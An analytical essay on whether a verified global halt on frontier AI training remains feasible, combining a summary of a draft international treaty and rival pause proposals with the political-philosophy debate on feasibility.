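# Whether a Global Halt on AI Development Is Becoming Infeasible, and Whether Present Action Can Keep It Possible

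## What a global halt on AI development would involve

A global halt on AI development is an internationally agreed and verified stop to the training of more capable general AI systems, with use of existing systems still allowed. No such agreement exists. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). The laboratories carried on. Proposals have since become far more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full treaty, article by article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),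 a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and is the most detailed plan so far.

### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It consists mainly of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them in current models. Developers find these weights through training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each step to make the next output slightly better. Training usually begins with a long phase called pre-training, which gives the model its general abilities, followed by post-training, which shapes it for particular uses such as answering questions or writing code.

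Training an AI model produces a file containing the model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, whose developers publish them for anyone to download, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

Proposals for a halt target the training of AI models because it is easier to monitor than their use. By Barnett's account, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from being created therefore has to watch a limited number of very large sites, whereas stopping people from running an existing model would mean watching small clusters everywhere.

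A training run's compute is the amount of calculation it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. People write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount above which the rules ban or monitor a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability because of algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year.

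### The draft agreement

The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its proponents think building it on the present course would probably end in human extinction. Since nobody knows where the dangerous point lies, they want to stop well short of it, before any system can automate AI research.

The halt would rely mainly on compute thresholds. The table lists them with the time a small and a very large cluster would take to reach each one. Cluster size is measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the times are based on the paper's assumption that chips run at half their rated speed.

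| Compute in a training run | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Up to about a week | Under two minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years | Up to just under three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years | From just under three hours |

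The ban would start at less training compute than some existing models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By the paper's count, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The draft does not try to recall them, because too many people hold copies of the open ones. It lets everyone keep running them but caps any further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, which rules out large modifications. The paper describes all these numbers as best guesses that need more study.

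A limit on training is hard to enforce unless someone can monitor the chips. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, to be in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters and bring them into compliance. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are under monitoring. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to an approved site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The figure of 16 follows from the times in the table, because someone with that much unmonitored hardware could reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

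According to the paper, a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Its appendix on locating chips has the authorities registering clusters of 10,000 on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 would not be registered until the second year, well past the 120-day deadline in the paper's treaty text. Most chips are in relatively few large sites, so early coverage would still be high as a share of the total. But the paper argues, in criticizing rival plans, that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

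Thresholds alone would not be enough for long, because better methods get more capability out of the same compute. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train across many scattered sites, and on better AI chips and how to make them. The proposal describes restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea" but treats it as unavoidable. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The treaty's technical body would sort the restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. This looks like the least settled part of the plan. Inspectors can count FLOP, but deciding whether a new idea materially advances general AI requires judgement, and either the United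 States or China could veto the technical body's ruling.

Those two countries would run the agreement through a council that acts by consensus and could admit other countries. Verification, or checking that members comply, would rely on inspectors in data centres, national intelligence services and whistleblowers. Members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions against a violator or a country outside the treaty, and as a last resort could sabotage or bomb AI facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

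During a halt, people could still use today's chatbots, and companies could still build products with them. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one, and the technical body could grant exemptions, even above the ban threshold, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But allowing existing models to run assumes that none of them is dangerous in use. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing systems could speed up AI research enough to matter. By late 2026 AI was helping to build its own successors, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an explainer from a nonprofit that gives career advice. If existing models had become dangerous to run by the time a halt began, governments would also have to police inference, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively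 difficult.

The agreement has no end date. It could last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and other safeguards are in place. The proposal acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would take losses, and the United States would give up its lead. It also acknowledges that inspections might leak secrets and that governments would gain powers open to authoritarian abuse, though according to the proposal the present course carries more of that risk.

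They do not expect countries to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches a staged route, which they label hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and some shared monitoring, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would then test verification and negotiate limits before the full treaty took effect. Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence. Actual diplomacy is still near the start of this route. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American account of the meeting also mentions a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these arrangements include neither enforcement nor verification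 and would not restrain either country's AI work.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a competing design, a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Members of the group add in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that older chips would then go out of service. The MIRI draft leaves training-capable chips in place and relies on inspectors to watch them. Scher and colleagues had considered shutting down chip production, which would lengthen the time a cheating party needs to build a dangerous system, but decided that the delay was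 not clearly worth the loss of useful chips. Inference-only chips are an attempt to gain that delay while still producing useful chips. Proponents of the hardwired pause acknowledge that how long it could last would still depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

### Why restraint has to be international

A company that stops alone falls further behind its rivals every week. They release better models and attract the customers, investors and researchers it might have had, so even firms that agree a slowdown would be safer do not want to go first.

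Countries have the same problem over a longer period. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough 2025 figures cover only the time needed to reach the frontier as it stood then, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond it. Still, on these estimates, a different developer would take the lead within months of a unilateral pause, and the original danger would return.

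Economic and military pressure would also make each government suspect the others of cheating, which is why Barnett holds that almost any sustained restraint would require international verification. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, similarly said that a real pause would need several large AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

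The draft forecasts that once the two leading powers agree, nearly all other states will follow, some for access to AI chips and some under threat of sanctions. Its main precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a mixed record. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. Scher and colleagues say that a halt could not tolerate even one such case.

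### A halt and the option to halt

Headlines in June 2026 said Anthropic was calling for a global freeze, but the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) were milder, stating that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that it would be good for the world to have the option of one. A slowdown differs from a freeze because development continues at a lower pace. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry for a slowdown in September 2026 and that other major developers backed him. A global freeze also differs from a pause by one company, which binds nobody else and ends when the company chooses. OpenAI, for example, paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely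 good at hacking, and then released the model.

The option to halt is the standing ability of major governments to impose a halt if they came to want one, whether or not they ever do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the infrastructure behind it an "Off Switch" and argue that, while people disagree about whether to halt, the ability to do so should be uncontroversial. That seems optimistic, since the infrastructure consists largely of inspections and registers of chips, which some people will dislike whatever they think of a halt. Barnett later makes the stronger argument that governments that only want to slow or steer AI need largely the same infrastructure as governments that want to stop it. He grants that this infrastructure would be less useful to governments content to rely on legal liability or company reports.

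People who want a halt argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction, an estimate Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, is far more risk than governments tolerate from any other technology. Opponents argue that a halt would delay AI's benefits and that a rival could cheat. President Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good", has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

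Neither the US nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI through regulation. That could change after an accident or as the systems grow more powerful, but by then the means of halting development may also have changed. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and warned that further advances in AI could weaken it. If governments wanted a halt in some later year, could they still achieve one?

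## What it means to call a political outcome feasible

Whether governments could still achieve a halt in some later year depends on which governments, and on what "could" means. Political philosophers study such questions as questions of feasibility. Their examples are mostly strikes, elections and global poverty, but a halt raises the same problems. The field is young, and philosophers still dispute its terms. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the debate, identifies three main accounts of the concept and serious difficulties in each.

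### Who would do it, and when

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, treats feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and the circumstances. An agent (a person or an organised group) has the power to bring about an outcome in certain circumstances if it is able to try and would succeed if it tried. The sentence "a halt is feasible" does not specify who would bring the halt about or in what circumstances.

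How feasible an outcome is can depend on which agent would bring it about. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) gives the example of North Koreans moving to Australia. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let them leave, since he only has to lift the restrictions, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on Kim.

A halt likewise looks more feasible the more governments the speaker counts as a single agent. The United States government could order American companies to stop training, but a global halt also needs China, whose decision Washington can influence but cannot make. If the agent is the United States and China together, it makes both decisions, but its inspections might not work and other countries might not follow. If the agent is all states together, no government is left out that could refuse, and the remaining obstacles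 are technical problems and private groups that hide chips.

The meaning of "we" can easily shift without our noticing. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) point out that people often say "we ought to do this" while thinking of other people who would have to do it. They insist that "we" must refer to the same group in claims about what we ought to do and what we can do. "We could stop AI if we wanted to" is probably true if "we" means every government on Earth, but false if it means the people in the room.

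It is also doubtful that all states together are an agent. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and groups that can decide together as agents, but not uncoordinated collections of people. In her example, a fruit-pickers' union could harvest a nearby vineyard's grapes before they go bad because it can direct its members, but a collection of unorganized individuals, only one of whom is willing, could not. For the same reason, she declines to call global carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could do its share. By that standard, the United States and China are hardly a single agent either. They have agreed to hold a dialogue, but they have no procedure for making binding decisions together. The council in the MIRI draft treaty would give them such a procedure.

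Southwood thinks this restriction leaves out too much of politics. Many of the most important political questions are about whether a disunited group can become united. An account that covers only agents either makes claims about such groups false or meaningless, or turns them into claims about each member. But even if every member can do its part, the group may still be unable to work together. That seems right for a halt, where cooperation is most of the difficulty. It is safest to ask what is feasible for each government separately, counting the likely behaviour of the others among its circumstances, and to treat "the United States and China together" as a hypothetical agent.

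A government also contains many agents. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) compares volunteers who campaign for better American health care in their spare time with the members of Congress and the president, who could pass the reform by voting for it and signing it. A limit on what the volunteers can do may barely affect the politicians. A campaign group that wants a halt differs in the same way from a president who could propose one.

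Finally, anyone who calls an outcome feasible needs to specify when it would happen and how long it would last. Someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class, so Lawford-Smith ties each claim to a period of time. She also treats duration as part of the outcome, so a ten-year halt and a one-year halt are different outcomes with different chances. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) rejects the common view that an outcome must be stable to be feasible. He notes that it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will knock it over. The two positions are compatible as long as people specify the length of the halt.

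### The binary test and the scalar test

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), proposed two tests, which much of the later debate either builds on or attacks. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, reproduces their wording, which in slightly plainer terms runs:

- **Binary test.** It is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome in given circumstances only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint.
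- **Scalar test.** One outcome is more feasible for its agent than another outcome is for another agent if, given the soft constraints, its agent is more likely to succeed on trying.

Hard constraints are limits that nobody can overcome, such as the laws of logic and nature. Gilabert's example is a union that demands a wage above the national average for every worker in the country, which no amount of solidarity can achieve. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural conditions that make success less likely without ruling it out. Workers are harder to unionise in a country where people prize individual competition, but organisers can do it, and the culture can change.

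Lawford-Smith writes the tests as probabilities. Let O be the outcome and A an action that some agent has available, and let P(O | A) be the probability of O given A. Then:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available action A.
- The scalar feasibility of O equals P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that gives O its best chance.

She uses the best action so that a halfhearted option does not make an outcome seem less feasible. For example, the feasibility of breaking a window is the chance that it breaks if someone throws a brick at it, however unlikely it is to break if they only stare at it.

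A halt is feasible in the binary sense, since no law of physics prevents governments from inspecting data centres or closing them. But that tells us very little. Lawford-Smith grants that binary feasibility is of little use in politics, because hardly anybody proposes to break the laws of nature. She thinks the useful question is how feasible something is, since a low chance of success can be worth taking for a great benefit, while a modest benefit may justify only a fairly safe attempt.

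In Gilabert's example, the strikers could ask for a 20% rise, which they would probably not get, or a 10% rise, which they probably would. If they are very poor, the near certainty of 10% may be the better choice even though 20% is the better outcome. People who want to restrain AI face a similar choice between a full halt and a weaker agreement, such as one requiring the parties to notify each other of large training runs. The weaker agreement may have a better chance, but it may achieve much less of what they want.

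Gilabert advises against turning the scale back into a yes or no by picking a cut-off, such as counting anything below a 5% chance as infeasible. Suppose a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in one try. The chance is about 2%, but you should obviously draw a card. Some supporters of a halt reason similarly, because they think the alternative may be human extinction. But you lose nothing by drawing a card, and you have no better option. A failed attempt at a halt could use up political goodwill that a smaller agreement needed, so a low chance of success matters more for a halt than in the card case.

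### Likely to succeed if tried

The scalar test measures the chance of success given that the agent tries. Brennan and Southwood were the first to propose defining feasibility this way, suggesting that "feasible" means having a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. They rejected two simpler definitions. Mere possibility is too weak a test because a person with no medical training could in principle make exactly the right movements and complete a brain operation, but nobody would call this feasible. Plain probability is too strict because a lazy father who will almost certainly stay in bed could still feasibly go to his daughter's hockey game. His absence is likely only because he is unlikely to try.

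Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as a matter of degree. She counts other people's motives among the soft constraints, but not the agent's own, partly for the moral reason that people should not escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. On her account, China's reluctance makes a global halt less feasible for the United States, but America's own reluctance does not.

How much effort something takes also doesn't determine how feasible it is. A man could stage his wife's favourite opera to save his marriage, though it would take all his time and money. Doubling his money by betting it all on black at a casino would take very little effort, but he would fail slightly more than half the time. Southwood similarly distinguishes whether something is feasible from whether it would require extreme sacrifice. The sacrifices a halt would require, such as giving up useful AI, are reasons a government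 might not want one. They make a halt less feasible only by making other governments, or the companies and voters whose help the government needs, less willing to cooperate.

### A worked example

Gilabert divides the path to an outcome into three steps: the agent decides to act, the agent acts, and the action has the desired effect. In a strike, the workers have to decide to strike, keep the strike going, and win the concession, and they can fail at any of these steps.

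Suppose the agent is the United States and China together, and the outcome is a halt. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Within some period, there is a 0.2 chance that both governments decide on a halt. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that they carry it out by concluding a treaty, registering chips and sending inspectors. If they carry it out, there is a 0.6 chance that it stops the training of more capable models everywhere.

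The overall chance of a halt is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. The chance given that both governments try is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Suppose the 0.2 chance that both try combines a 0.5 chance that the United States decides on a halt and a 0.4 chance that China joins if it does. The chance of a halt given that the United States decides on one is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

| Question | What it takes for granted | Calculation | Answer |
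|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a halt? | Nothing | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Can the United States bring one about? | The United States tries | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Can the United States and China bring one about? | Both try | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Would a halt work once in place? | Both have carried it out | 0.6 | 0.60 |

All four answers are about the same imaginary world, yet the highest is ten times the lowest, and people could call any of them the feasibility of a halt. Lawford-Smith mostly assumes that the agent chooses to act, which gives 0.30, but at the end of her paper she assumes that the agent performs the action, which would give 0.60 if the action is the whole programme of treaty and inspections. Gilabert separated the steps partly to prevent this kind of inconsistency.

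The 0.5 in this multiplication is the chance that governments follow through in futures where they decide on a halt, and in those futures something has probably frightened them. If someone could make them decide tomorrow, in their present mood, they might well follow through less often. Lawford-Smith notes that conditional probabilities cause this general kind of trouble in decision theory, and that feasibility could instead be defined by what would happen if the agent were to act. For a halt, the two definitions could give quite different numbers.

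### Why people disagree about whether a halt is possible

People often disagree about whether a halt is possible because they have different rows of the table in mind. One person says a halt is impossible because Washington and Beijing will never agree to it. Another says it is possible because large data centres are easy to find and inspectors can count chips. The first doubts that the governments would agree, while the second assumes they have agreed and considers whether a halt would work. Both are right in the invented example, where a halt is very unlikely but two willing governments would have a fair chance of achieving one.

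The claims in the real debate divide in the same way. When Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient, they assumed a decision to adopt it. President Trump's opposition to controls is relevant to whether that decision will be made, so neither is evidence against the other.

People who sort the claims this way can still disagree about whether a halt would work once in place, which depends on hidden chips and better algorithms. They can also disagree about how much anyone can raise the chance that governments will decide to try, and some do not want a halt. But if one side multiplies by 0.2 and the other does not, no evidence will settle their disagreement.

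Which figure to use depends on who needs it and why. A small country planning for the next ten years needs the forecast, 0.06, because it has little influence on the decision. An adviser to the American president needs something like 0.12, since the president can settle America's decision but not China's. For judging whether two governments are to blame for failing to stop, 0.30 is more relevant. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues more generally that the leading accounts describe constraints from an observer's position, and that an account meant to guide action should take the acting agent's perspective.

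### When the obstacle is that nobody will try

Wiens thinks the conditional account leaves out too much by assuming that the agent tries. He quotes a former Indian civil servant who said it was "not feasible" for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because of the likely harm to growth. Wiens thinks the government's reluctance is part of what makes going further infeasible. He adds that such reluctance need not be selfish, since well-meaning but cautious agents may be unable to bring themselves to start cooperating when the stakes are high and they can't be sure others will cooperate. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down this way between the two world wars.

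The United States and China are in a similar situation. Each might prefer that both stop but refuse to go first for fear that the other would cheat. Treating them as a single agent that tries to stop ignores this problem.

The conditional account already reflects justified fear of cheating, because a partner who is likely to cheat lowers the chance that a halt works once in place. It leaves out only fear that exceeds the real risk, but governments that know little about each other's laboratories may have a lot of that fear.

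Wiens's own account starts from the production possibility frontier, which in economics is the limit on the combinations of goods an economy can make with its workers, materials and technology. He extends it to politics by counting technology, money, institutions and motivation as resources. An outcome is feasible only if it lies within the frontier, meaning that people could reach it with the resources they have or could obtain. They can convert some resources into others, for instance by using money and institutions to build political support, but only to a limited extent, and resources used for one goal are not available for another.

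The requirements also have to be met together. In Wiens's illustration, a goal needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to raise each of these separately but not all at once. A halt would need trained inspectors, working relations between intelligence services, and several years of political support, all at the same time. A government might manage any one of these by neglecting the others. Silva objects to adding up unrelated goals in this way. To find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, he does not first check whether he could also make every other dish he likes. Wiens's point still holds for the several parts of one goal.

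The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Wiens counts as a limit only what people are incapable of being motivated to do, so a halt that both governments refuse today could still lie within the frontier if persuasion or an accident could change their minds. Hamlin, who splits feasibility into four aspects (resources, values, human motives and institutions), calls the difference between the accounts relatively minor. For a halt, the difference matters mainly where reluctance is deepest. Wiens's account does not produce a probability, and he is sceptical that anyone can locate the frontier with confidence beyond the medium term. Any probability assigned to a halt deserves the same scepticism.

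### "Can't" and "won't"

How much people's unwillingness to do something should count against its feasibility depends on the difference between "can't" and "won't". *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but which you will almost certainly never do. Estlund concludes that the fact that people won't do something doesn't show that they can't, and that an action is feasible for a person who would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. He adds that people who are too selfish to bring themselves to stop littering still ought to stop.

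Gilabert accepts that "won't" is no excuse but thinks the littering case proves less than Estlund wants it to. Selfish people find it hard to stop, but they are not unable to. A phobia would be a real case of "can't". Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps is so terrified of jellyfish that he cannot try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible on the conditional account, which seems wrong to many people. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that one defense of the account against such cases fails. Gilabert's definition avoids the problem by requiring that the agent be able to try. Zofia Stemplowska offers a different repair, which Carey also describes. On her view, an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive, even one nobody could offer, would get the agent to try, and the agent would then be likely to succeed.

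By any of these standards, present American and Chinese policy on a halt looks like a case of "won't". Governments have reversed policies they had called settled, and it is easy to conceive of an incentive, such as a disaster caused by AI, that would lead these two to change theirs. The closest equivalent of a phobia in a government is probably an institution that cannot reach a decision. Wiens lists veto points, where one person or body can block a collective choice, among the limits on what states can do. A president who wanted a halt but could not get a treaty through the legislature would face a kind of "can't", although every legislator who voted against it would be a case of "won't".

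### Luck, and the line between hard and soft

Stemplowska raised a different objection to the binary test. An untrained person could, by sheer luck, perform open-heart surgery successfully. No law of nature forbids this, so it seems to count as feasible under the test. She thinks a sensible account has to consider whether the person could do it intentionally, which depends on knowledge and skill. Silva replies that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith already have skill in mind. On his reading, an agent must have the know-how, the physical and mental capacity to use it, and usually the opportunity. This reading makes the account more plausible, but it is stricter than Lawford-Smith's formula, under which any chance above zero is enough. Silva allows that a 0.001% chance might count as very low feasibility rather than none.

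This point matters for a halt because AI training could stop by luck. If a war destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories, the training of larger models might stall for years. That would not give any government the ability to halt AI, and there would be no agreement or verification.

Wiens also rejects the distinction between hard and soft constraints. He argues that political will, money and institutional capacity can grow only up to some ceiling, and that because the ceiling is a hard limit, all constraints belong in a single set. Silva replies that if such a ceiling exists, it was a hard constraint all along, and there can still be soft constraints below it. For example, he argues that America has the resources for better health care, and that the obstacles are a political culture and interests that people could change.

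I think Silva is right on the logical point, but his argument leaves a practical problem. Wiens remarks that these ceilings are difficult if not impossible to discern. Nobody knows how much intrusion by foreign inspectors the American or Chinese government could ever accept, so anyone who calls that limit soft or hard is partly guessing.

### One word, several questions

In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery doubts that feasibility has one correct definition. Whether participatory democracy is feasible, for example, depends on what we hold fixed. It may well be infeasible if people's present preferences and the electoral system stay as they are, but it is feasible if only the laws of physics stay fixed. Many natural readings lie between these two, and Guillery sees no reason to treat any of them as the proper one.

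The right reading of "feasible" depends on the decision being made. A small party deciding whether to seek votes in parliament for participatory democracy should take the other parties' present views as given. If it is deciding whether to spend years changing public opinion, it should not, since those views are what it hopes to change. Likewise, a diplomat deciding whether to propose a halt at next month's summit has to treat the other side's position as fixed, while a campaigner with a ten-year plan does not. Both may be right if the diplomat calls a halt infeasible and the campaigner works for one.

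Guillery does allow for one common core. Once it is clear which facts stay fixed, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent could bring it about through intentional action, using a real competence, and in a way that would not easily have failed. This also deals with the case of the lucky surgeon. Guillery grants that the argument is not conclusive. A defender of a single definition could reply that Gilabert's already has a place for the circumstances, and that much of what Guillery wants to vary could go there. It is less clear where to put the agent's own motives, which the conditional account always leaves out and Guillery would sometimes count.

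Carey reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people use feasibility claims. They use them to decide which options are worth discussing, to assign blame, to make predictions, and to compare proposals. In the invented example, 0.06 is a prediction and 0.30 is a better basis for blame. Carey's view implies that neither figure is the true feasibility of a halt. That view is probably the most useful one for the AI debate, as long as people say which question they are answering.

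### Which limits on a halt are hard

Lawford-Smith calls more limits "hard" than most people would. She includes limits nobody can ever overcome, but also some that hold only for a time, such as the absolute size of a builder's workforce, and some that hold only for a particular agent. It is clearer to call only permanent, universal limits "hard", and to say so when a limit is temporary or applies only to a particular agent.

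| Limit | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the training of models that already exist | Hard | The past is fixed |
| A halt cannot be verified if no state allows any checks | Hard | It is a contradiction |
| Governments cannot register every cluster of 16 H100s on the first day | Hard for a time | Finding them takes people and months of work |
| A small state cannot order American laboratories to stop | Hard for that state | It has no authority over them |
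| The American government opposes controls | Soft for other governments | Its policy can change |
| Each power fears that the other would cheat | Soft | Inspections and experience can reduce the fear |
| Companies and investors would lose money | Soft | They can resist, but governments can overrule or compensate them |

Some limits are neither clearly hard nor clearly soft constraints. Tracking down every copy of a published model's weights breaks no law of nature, so it passes the binary test, but no government has a realistic chance of doing it. Calling this difficulty a soft constraint would misleadingly suggest that enough effort could remove it. It is better to say that the scalar feasibility of finding every copy is close to zero, and to plan on copies staying in circulation.

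Hard limits can also help a halt. A small cluster can do only so much arithmetic in a month, however rich or determined its owner is, and the MIRI draft relies on this when it leaves such clusters unmonitored. But methods keep improving, so developers can get more out of the same amount of arithmetic.

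## How a political option is lost by degrees

The limits on a halt change from year to year. Better training methods tighten some of them, and a change of policy in Washington or Beijing could loosen others. A government's immediate options may therefore differ from those it would have after years of preparation.

### Feasible now and feasible later

Philosophers distinguish synchronic feasibility, which is what an agent can bring about now, from diachronic feasibility, which is what it can bring about over time. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, gives the example of someone who cannot shoot a hostage-taker now because she has no gun, but could fetch one and do it later. Similarly, governments could not verify a halt this month, because they have no register of chips and no trained inspectors, but they could build the register and train the inspectors.

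Writers on the subject mostly discuss gains, such as a fairer society that later generations might reach, but options can also close. Lawford-Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the political theorist Geoffrey Hawthorn the idea that a path of development can be open at one time and lost forever at another. For example, a rescuer who leaves to get a gun may return to find the hostages dead. Governments that prepare for a halt have the same problem, since AI development continues while they prepare.

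Dennett also held that a question about what is possible needs a starting point and a list of allowed moves. For a halt, the starting point might be the chips and models that exist in late 2026, and the allowed moves might include treaties and inspections but not war.

### Reaching a halt and keeping one

An outcome is accessible if the agent can reach it from here, and stable if it would last once reached. Lawford-Smith imagines a group that forces rich countries to share their wealth by threatening them with nuclear weapons. The group could produce global equality, but the rich countries would probably retaliate, and it would not last.

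A halt could fail because governments never agree to it or because they can't maintain it. After a frightening accident, the United States and China might sign a treaty within weeks, only for cheaper training methods to let others get around it a year later. Or inspectors might have everything they need to maintain a halt for decades while the two governments are at war and not speaking to each other. The claim that the option to halt is closing could refer to either problem, and the remedies differ. Diplomacy makes a halt easier to reach, while better monitoring mainly makes it easier to keep.

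Gilabert points out that people's decision to start a transition may depend on whether they think its destination is stable. A government that expects a halt to collapse within two years has little reason to accept the losses it would bring. So a technical change that makes a halt harder to keep can also make it harder to reach.

### Two objections

Wiens thinks the idea of diachronic feasibility is confused. He argues that if people can reach an outcome through a long series of steps, it was feasible all along by a complicated route.

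Silva replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6% of Americans in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but younger and more tolerant generations also replaced older ones. In 2017, 73% of Millennials supported same-sex marriage, compared with 41% of people born between 1928 and 1945. Silva concludes that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any series of steps, and became so only later, partly because of a generational change that campaigners did not cause.

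Wiens could answer that legalisation by 2015 had a fair chance all along, and that only legalisation in 1988 did not. Once both sides date their claims, much of the disagreement seems to be about wording. His objection is also weaker when an option is lost than when one is gained. Silva mentions, in another context, that he cannot prevent the Second World War because he cannot travel through time. Some governments in the 1930s probably could have prevented it. No route, however complicated, leads to that outcome today, so preventing the war really has gone from feasible to infeasible.

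The political philosopher David Miller and Wiens also object that people cannot see far enough ahead to judge what will become feasible. Someone who takes a first step towards a distant goal cannot know whether their descendants will take the next one. Silva replies that "long term" can mean anything from 10 years to 140, and that over a few decades good institutions can reduce the need for prediction. His example is a sunrise law, a law passed now that takes effect many years later, so people who would block an immediate change have less reason to fight it. He argues that if Americans amended their constitution today to ban meat advertising in fifty years, a large fall in meat consumption could become highly feasible by then, because amendments are so hard to repeal. He concedes that nobody can assess what will be feasible in 500 years.

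For AI, the horizon is probably much closer than that. Surveys had tracked attitudes to marriage for decades, but nobody has comparable data on what a model trained in 2036 will be able to do. A sunrise treaty on AI would also be harder to write than a sunrise law on cars. France decided in 2017 to ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040, when a petrol car will still be recognisable, but a compute threshold written today would be out of date long before then.

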